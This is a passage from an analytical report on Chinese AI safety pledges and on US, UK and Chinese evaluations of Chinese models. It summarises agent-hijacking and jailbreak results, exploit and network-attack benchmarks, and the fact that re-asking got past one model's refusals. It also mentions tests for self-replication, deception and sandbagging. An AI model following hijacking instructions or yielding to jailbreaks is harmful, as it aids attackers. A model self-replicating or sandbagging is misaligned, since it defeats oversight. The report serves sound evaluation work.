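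But the revision also removed the references to "uncontrollable elements" and to bias and discrimination in agents and robots. AI Frontiers describes the new version as putting marginally more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. That is true for misuse, but the revised research commitment contains less about loss of control than the 2024 one.

AI Frontiers also reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but the revised text names no company signatories, so it doesn't record a refusal by DeepSeek. The text describes itself as an initiative by members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network formed in February 2025. The founding members that Concordia lists are all universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. CAICT said it would carry out the new version with the companies that had signed, and DeepSeek had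 signed the 2024 text. An assessor shouldn't record DeepSeek as having withdrawn unless a list of companies that joined the second round turns up without its name.

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate AIIA-led commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia mentions them briefly in an account of how Chinese authorities responded to OpenClaw, an agent program that spread rapidly in China that winter, and does not name the signatories or give the terms. The general pledge had 22 signatories, but the difference could simply mean that fewer of them build agents.

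### How to check a pledge

An assessor first turns a clause of a pledge into something an outsider could observe and sets a date by which it should exist. The assessor then searches the places where the company would be likely to put the evidence, and records the result even if the search found nothing. The result depends heavily on the choices made in these steps, as with Zhipu's promise to have its models tested before release.

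The signatories of the December commitments promised to "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update", but the clause doesn't require them to publish the results. The transparency clause requires them to disclose governance measures, which Zhipu could do by describing its testing procedure without giving any scores. A fair check would therefore look for published results for the exact version Zhipu released, but also count weaker evidence, such as a named testing team, a description of the tests, or a plain statement that they took place.

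The deadline for testing each model released after 24 December 2024 is its release date. A result that appears a month after launch shows that Zhipu tested the model at some point, but not that it kept its promise to test before release.

The search covers technical reports, model cards and release notes in Chinese and English, CAICT's disclosure website, and anything the company has told outside surveys. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), Zhipu answered "Yes" when asked whether its latest flagship model was the same version that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations. If true, this means Zhipu ran a final round of evaluations and did not alter the model afterwards, but it doesn't show which risks the tests covered, who ran them or how the model did. OpenAI also chose "Yes", but explained that it had evaluated an earlier checkpoint (a saved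 stage of training) and confirmed the automated results on the final one, so the same answer can cover rather different procedures.

The record for this release should then read something like "testing claimed, content unknown", with the date of the search, because companies can change their pages. "Broken" would be wrong because the clause doesn't require publication, and "kept" would rely on the company's own claim. The evidence also varies by model. For GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Zhipu said it would publish the weights only after completing safety evaluations, which gives outsiders a sequence of events to check.

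In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce such findings. A single anonymous source is poor evidence that the tests were any good, but it is a reason to record "no published results" for DeepSeek rather than "no testing".

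### What the checks of the Seoul signatories found

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they include a promise to publish a safety framework. A company with no public framework after the deadline has missed that commitment, even if it has one for internal use.

The Seoul Tracker, an accountability website, sorted the commitments into five areas and looked for evidence that signatories had implemented them by the February 2025 summit in Paris. Zhipu had almost nine months to do so, but the tracker found no evidence in any of the five areas, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, an article in the China and AI newsletter Inferential Gap (2026). The finding counts heavily against Zhipu on its promise to publish a safety framework, but it is weaker evidence about promises the company could keep privately, such as assessing risks.

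Any check on MiniMax and 01.AI needs a later deadline, because they signed three days before the Paris summit opened. No company could write a serious framework in that time unless it had started earlier.

Zhipu nevertheless used its signature in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, which describes it as the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit. This is true, but it isn't evidence that Zhipu kept the promise. By the time the shares were listed in January 2026, two other Chinese companies had also signed.

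In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) assessed Zhipu more favorably, listing its status as "Safety Framework is published & Implementation in progress".

Both could be accurate, since a company can publish a framework and still fall short of the other commitments. Zhipu might also have published something between the two dates. But the table also relies on what companies say about themselves. It puts Anthropic and xAI in its top category, "substantially implemented", based on their survey responses. Zhipu has the same status as OpenAI, and its status looks better than those of Google DeepMind and Meta, for which the Institute could not tell how far implementation had gone. Zhipu is unlikely to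 have gone further than Google DeepMind in practice, so the categories probably reflect how much companies disclosed about implementation more than how good their frameworks are.

An assessor could settle the dispute over Zhipu's framework by checking whether the document the Institute counted names specific severe risks, sets a threshold for each, and commits Zhipu to stopping if it cannot reduce the risk. A general safety policy without these would count as published but would not meet the Seoul text. Until someone shows that the document has them, the safest entry for Zhipu is "framework reported, contents disputed".

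Western signatories weren't uniformly better. AI Frontiers calls global compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy", and the uncertain entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are consistent with that. AI Frontiers reports that the Chinese signatories did worse as a group, but there were only three, and none was DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. We therefore can't infer from their record how the largest Chinese developers would have behaved if they had signed.

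### Convergence with the West, or promises nobody enforces

Singer argued that the December commitments showed a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the West on the need for safeguards. He based much of his case on how pledges work in China. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the AIIA, so a promise made through them has some state authority behind it. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis of China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Chinese government had also launched its own AI governance initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Singer thought the domestic safety pledge might similarly come before wider Chinese participation in the Seoul commitments.

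He set out his expectations on 28 January 2025, two weeks before the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign before the summit. No other Chinese company seems to have followed over the next several months, even as the domestic pledge grew from 17 to 22 signatories. Most developers who joined a pledge joined the domestic one, which has no thresholds.

Singer's point about regulation has held up better, though the evidence is ambiguous. The government published its guidelines on agents in May 2026, three months after the 13 companies signed the agent commitments, which is the order he described. But the industry ministry's vulnerability database had published its first warning about OpenClaw on 5 February, around the time the companies signed, and several other agencies followed. The government would probably have acted on agents without the commitments.

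One reason for scepticism about the pledges is weak enforcement. Concordia considers the December commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety, but says that they have no binding enforcement measures and that both pledges are limited by being voluntary. The December signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but they name no one who can inspect them and no penalty for breaking the commitments. Nothing in the commitments ties a company's filing with the CAC, a different authority from the ministry behind CAICT, to whether the company keeps them.

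CAICT is the obvious body to check compliance, but it isn't very independent of the companies. It drafted the pledge, asked for the disclosures and published the totals. In the same report, it thanks Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their guidance and support. Its figures may still be right, and companies may give a body they trust information that they wouldn't give a critic. But nobody outside the arrangement has confirmed that the companies' practices work. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University made the general demand for such evidence in the title of an article, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026).

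The sceptics' argument also applies to the Seoul commitments, because no regulator enforces them either. But the Seoul promises are specific enough for an outsider to tell when a company breaks them. The Seoul Tracker could mark Zhipu as having shown nothing because the commitments called for a document by a set date. Breaches of the December commitments are much harder for outsiders to detect, so the good rate of participation in CAICT's exercise is less impressive than it would be for a stricter pledge.

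The Chinese and Western pledges converge on organisation, routine security and red-teaming, where the texts are similar and companies have reported some action. The Chinese companies' domestic pledge has no equivalent of the thresholds or the promise not to deploy, and the three companies that accepted these terms in the Seoul text have yet to show clearly that they follow them. CAICT's proposed testing of the disclosures could change how much the domestic pledge is worth as evidence, but only if CAICT names the companies, which it has not historically done when publishing test results.

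## US and British government tests of Chinese models

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The US government has tested Chinese models this way and published the results since 2025, and the British government began publishing its own comparisons in 2026.

The American tester, CAISI, is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST, it was the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST has since renamed it CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its current duties evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. It published its evaluations of Chinese models up to September 2026 under the name CAISI.

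### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI also had to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, the state of international competition, and any security holes or foreign influence in rival countries' systems. It published its first report under this mandate on 30 September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises it.

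CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its revised version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, of which the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

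CAISI found larger differences in security. In hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

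The hijacking and narrative results are hard to interpret because NIST's summary gives only the ratios. A hijacking ratio of 12 could mean rates of 12% and 1% or rates of 96% and 8%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing a model for its agents. The jailbreak rates also happen to differ by a factor of about 12, so the two findings are easy to confuse.

NIST marked the page as updated on 20 November 2025 but did not say what had changed, so anyone citing the evaluation should give the date of the version they used. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the evaluators called their findings preliminary and limited to the domains they tested.

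### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results on 12 December. It judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, both models scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. K2 Thinking did much better in mathematics, slightly outscoring GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

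CAISI reported no jailbreak or hijacking tests for K2 Thinking. It measured censorship as the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agreed with in its answers. K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its questions since September, so these percentages aren't comparable with the earlier finding of four times as many narratives.

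CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, measured only capability. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It reported no tests of refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking or political narratives, so the evaluation does not show how well DeepSeek protected the model against misuse.

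CAISI calculates the lag with a method inspired by Item Response Theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats an exam as evidence about the students and the questions at once, because a student who answers hard questions correctly is probably able and a question that able students get wrong is probably hard. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

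pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each domain equal weight. It then converts them to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

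CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag averages very uneven results. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics benchmark, but V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private. Weighting the domains differently would change the estimate. CAISI also counted only publicly released models. By April, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it offered only to selected cyber defenders, so the gap to the best existing model was probably larger than eight months.

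### Zhipu's GLM models and Kimi K3

CAISI examined safeguards again when it assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which NIST (2026) released on 17 July, found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

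CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak.

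When CAISI instead gave GLM-5.2 ten multi-step tasks in developing software exploits, without stating an openly malicious purpose, the model refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The biology test is more relevant than the others to the question of help with weapons, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 could give a user working instructions.

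The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and shortly before it was due to publish the weights. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

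The institutes also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of these tests.

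In late November 2026, the most recent CAISI evaluation of a Chinese model on NIST's list of publications was of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. CAISI published the evaluation on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' 2026 report for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. NIST estimated that the model trails leading American systems by around four months, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

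### The British estimate of the cyber gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. The two models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese. They performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. UK AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

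The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding vulnerabilities or breaking encryption. The tasks range from what a technically literate beginner could do to what requires over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

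On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. UK AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks to test on, and a model may stall either because it lacks a cyber skill or because it can't keep to a long plan.

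UK AISI uses the gap to estimate how much time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get a comparable model without the same safeguards. Attackers could also run such a model cheaply. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to maximize their performance. It also cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

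### Capability, safeguards and the company

A government report on a Chinese model can combine results on what the model can do, how hard it is to misuse, and how its developer behaves. Some reports cover only one of these.

| Model | Capability | Refusals and jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Political narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Broad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Broad | No | No | Yes |
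| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Broad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | Cyber only | Only whether it attempted the cyber tasks | No | No |

What a capability result means for safety depends on the capability tested. A high score in mathematics is usually good for users, while a high score on ExploitBench means that the model could help an attacker, and the same lag calculation can cover both. A shrinking lag in cyber ability increases the potential harm from releasing weights, so the developer's testing and safeguards matter more, but it doesn't show that the developer was careless.

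Safeguard results reflect safety practice more directly, since developers decide how much effort to put into refusal training. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 in CAISI's safeguard tests, which is some evidence that Zhipu worked on refusals, but the models come from different companies and are a year apart.

The political narrative results mostly reflect China's content rules. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with official talking points much more in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with this. The results matter to someone who relies on the model for news or history, but they provide almost no evidence about frontier risk.

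According to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, Zhipu had published claims about the model's coding but no benchmark results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. This finding, listed under "Developer's Self-Reported Results", is the report's most direct evidence about the company. It concerns disclosure, and anyone can check it against Zhipu's own pages.

### Comparing open weights with hosted services

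An open-weight model runs without its developer's filters on other people's machines, so testers comparing it with closed models have to decide whether to leave the closed models' filters on.

For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of the American models with the added filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. For the security and safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them, with filters on. In all tests, it ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without added filters, because this is how they would run if a user hosted them. CAISI did not query Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own services, and it warns that tests of those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

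Whether CAISI's comparison is fair depends on its purpose. It works well for judging how much risk a release adds to the world, which requires comparing the products as people can actually get them. GLM-5.2 is available without filters, Opus 4.8 isn't, and the difference between them is a real consequence of Zhipu's decision to publish the weights. The comparison may even understate the risk from the open models, since CAISI did not test versions with the refusal training removed and describes its results as a lower bound.

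The same comparison is an unfair measure of how carefully Zhipu trained its model, because it includes the American companies' filters but leaves out any that Zhipu runs on its own service. A better test would compare an open-weight Chinese model with an open-weight American one, such as gpt-oss, or one company's hosted service with another's. *Security Stress Test*, a private evaluation from the research group FAR.AI, tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's hosted service and still found its safeguards brittle, which suggests that DeepSeek's filters, if it has any, would not have narrowed the gap much.

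The institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. They had switched off the filters on the American models in the same tests, so the Kimi K3 report does not compare how well the two sides' safeguards work. It does show that Kimi K3 is available without effective protection against this kind of use, and that the American models are better at carrying out attacks.

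### Working through the 94% figure

The best-known result in these reports is that R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This figure measures safeguards rather than capability, since a much weaker model could also answer 94% of the requests. It also counts responses whether or not they were useful. CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 scored the detail in each answer separately and found that jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. The NIST summary of the DeepSeek evaluation has no such measure, so we don't know how many of R1-0528's responses would have helped anyone cause harm.

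The choice of reference models was reasonable but narrow. CAISI picked the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, which favours DeepSeek. The four American models came only from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from Google, Meta or xAI might have done worse than 8%, so the figure describes two leading companies better than it describes American developers in general. Of the four, gpt-oss was the only one that users could download, as they could R1-0528. Its rate would be the closest available match for R1-0528's, but NIST's summary doesn't give it separately.

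The comparison also appears to have set DeepSeek's weights, run without added filters, against American models run as hosted services. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the company's programming interface. Filters on the American side could account for part of the 86-point gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, because GLM-5.2 also had no added filters when CAISI tested it and still refused most malicious cyber requests under a public jailbreak. The two tests used different requests, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that a Chinese developer can build considerable resistance into the weights and that open release did not make R1-0528's result unavoidable.

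The 94% figure is evidence that DeepSeek released a model whose refusals failed against a common technique that the company could have tested beforehand. This counts modestly against its safety practice in 2025. The figure doesn't show that DeepSeek is 12 times less careful than OpenAI, and it can't be applied to V4 Pro, for which CAISI published no safeguard results.

### How far to trust the results

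The most common objection to CAISI's reports is political. CAISI publishes them because the president told it to evaluate Chinese models, and when the first came out, Lutnick announced that it was "clear that American AI dominates". The mandate affects what CAISI looks for. It tested whether models repeat the Chinese government's narratives, but not whether they repeat the American government's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI likely has its own political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows the gap between the two countries widening, while an independent index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows it fairly steady.

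The reports are less one-sided than the press statements. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek was more expensive for its quality, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Zhipu recommends, which raised the scores by 5–10%. Its use of that prompt suggests that the agency was not only trying to make Chinese models look bad.

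CAISI can still choose what to test and what to publish. It committed to the benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the scores, but it has never explained why that evaluation had no safeguard tests when the previous DeepSeek evaluation did.

Small test sets make some results less certain than others. The test of malicious cyber requests had 30 requests, so each one moves the score by more than three percentage points. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes gave their estimate of its overall cyber ability a wider margin of error because it was based on a single benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report dated 8 July and 24% in the joint report two weeks later, so differences of a few points between models are weak evidence of a difference in ability. The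 difference in arbitrary code execution, none of 41 tasks against an average of 20, is far too large to be due to chance.

Another weakness of the Kimi K3 report is that, as Shen notes, it does not name the top American models in its headline comparison, so outsiders cannot check whether those models are available to the public. For GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI named every model, gave scores with margins of error, and described its hardware, settings and token budgets. It also first reproduced some of Zhipu's own results to make sure it was running the model correctly.

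Developers can't train on the unseen questions in private tests such as PortBench, which makes these tests a good check on scores that companies report for themselves. The largest gaps for V4 Pro were on PortBench, on a cyber benchmark and on a partly private reasoning test, and the smallest were mostly on well-known public tests. Training on the public questions could explain part of that pattern, but so could a real weakness in longer tasks, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench to find out.

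The best reason to believe the cyber results is that other testers got similar ones. UK AISI works under a different government and has no mandate to evaluate Chinese models as such. On its short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed level with Opus 4.6, the same result CAISI got. The two institutes are not fully independent, since they test some models together and CAISI runs its evaluations with Inspect, a tool that UK AISI publishes. Irregular, a private security firm, reported that GLM-5.3 gave the strongest performance it had recorded from an openly available model, according to The Straits Times. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute found in an assessment published on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

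There is much less agreement to draw on for safeguards, because UK AISI barely tested them for its post. It noted that V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task and that repeating the request got past the refusal. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that refusals in open models don't hold up well, but UK AISI did not try to measure how well V4 Pro's refusals hold up.

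## Tests run in China by Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT

Chinese rules don't oblige developers to red-team their frontier models regularly. The system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government. Jeffrey Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in ChinAI, quotes an interview in which Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law discussed this.

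Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and CAICT run tests of their own, but none of them can make a developer delay a release.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a joint proposal, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. To establish in advance which test results would be alarming, it defines red lines, which mark outcomes the drafters consider intolerable, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line.

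Shanghai AI Lab had set out this idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), named after the diagonal on a chart along which safety and capability rise at the same pace. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while a more capable one needs stricter safety protocols. The lab's researchers meant the yellow line to supplement company policies such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

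The framework bases its lines on a combination of the environment in which the model runs, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. If the unacceptable outcome is a blackout caused by a cyberattack, an assessor would ask where the model runs and who could stop it, who might use it for such an attack, and which step the attacker couldn't manage alone, such as writing a working exploit. The blackout is the red line, and the yellow line is the scenario that could lead to it, which a tester can simulate.

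A model's results then put it in one of three zones. A developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely if it keeps monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A developer should hold off on deploying or further developing a red-zone model until it has reduced the risk. Each zone is linked to a course of action, as are the thresholds in the Seoul commitments but not the "realistic" baselines of December 2024. The framework is not binding, however, so a developer could still release a red-zone model.

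### What Shanghai AI Lab found in 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab tested the scheme on 18 models available by 10 July 2025 and published the results that month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The table gives the findings.

| Risk area | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden string; turning a software flaw into a working exploit | No model crossed the yellow line |
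| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights, code and software environment to other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose in a test | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
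| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and refusal to share it | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The lab said it would need detailed threat modelling before claiming more about biology and chemistry. It also noticed that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

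These results are limited evidence about Chinese developers. Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The lab didn't test any models from Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax, or its own InternLM models. The largest Alibaba model tested had 72 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek's, so a green result for Alibaba may partly reflect the small size of its models.

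A green rating in this scheme doesn't show that a developer follows good safety practice. DeepSeek's R1-0528 stayed below the yellow line for cyber offence, but jailbreaks got past its refusals in CAISI's test two months later.

The cyber result is also out of date. A year later, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack used by the British and American institutes once, which no model in the lab's 2025 sample seemed close to doing. The February 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), updates the lab's tests in five risk areas and adds ways to reduce the risks, which the first edition mostly left to others.

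### How Concordia AI's monitoring platform works

A one-off report can't show whether things are getting better or worse. Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025 to repeat the same tests as new models come out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Concordia selects models from leading developers. The first report covered 15 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.
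2. It tests what each model can do in four domains: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.
3. It tests how safely the model behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful questions, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly.
4. It turns the results into a capability score and a safety score.
5. It joins the two scores into a risk index for each domain. The index goes up with dangerous capability and down with safety.

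Most of the tests are benchmarks made by other researchers. The cyber tests include WMDP-Cyber, which measures knowledge of cyberattacks, and Cybench, in which models try to break into systems to find a hidden piece of text. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find errors in a biological protocol. The table shows the models' safety results from the first report.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Better models | Worse models |
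|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench, biology | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
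| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed above 80 in every test of jailbreak resistance.

The models became more capable over the year before the first report. The best score on WMDP-Cyber rose from 68.9 to 88.0, and the best score on Cybench rose from 25 to 40. Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, and two beat them at planning DNA cloning experiments. The models' knowledge relevant to chemical weapons grew only slightly.

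Concordia's best-known finding is that the highest risk index rose over the same year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The highest index in each domain belongs to the riskiest model released so far, so one risky release can raise it, but safer releases by other companies can't lower it. The percentages therefore don't describe the typical model.

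The differences between developers are more useful for judging safety practice. The GPT and Claude families had low indices in all four domains throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the period and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. New models are rarely weaker than the ones they replace, so the later falls probably came from better refusals. That is modest evidence that DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax put some work into safeguards during 2025, though DeepSeek's clearly still needed a lot of improvement when CAISI ran its tests.

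Concordia AI has continued the series in 2026, and the trend looks worse. On 29 May it headlined its first-quarter report with the finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July, and by that summer the platform scored 47 models. The headline of a 12 August update was that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

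The headline doesn't name the threshold or the models, so its significance is unclear. If the threshold resembles a yellow line, crossing it is a reason for stronger safeguards. If it resembles a red line, Concordia would be claiming that companies had released models that should be held back under its own framework, and it would probably have announced that more prominently. The severalfold rise is also hard to compare with the earlier rises of 17% to 50%, because a new version of an index often comes with new benchmarks or weights, which can change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

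### What one number hides

How safe the models appear depends heavily on the choice of test. On SciKnowEval, 40% of the models refuse more than 80% of harmful questions, but only 15% do on SOSBench, the other biology benchmark in the table.

The rule that joins capability to safety matters at least as much. Take a simple one, which multiplies a model's capability by the share of safety it lacks:

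risk = C × (1 − S/100)

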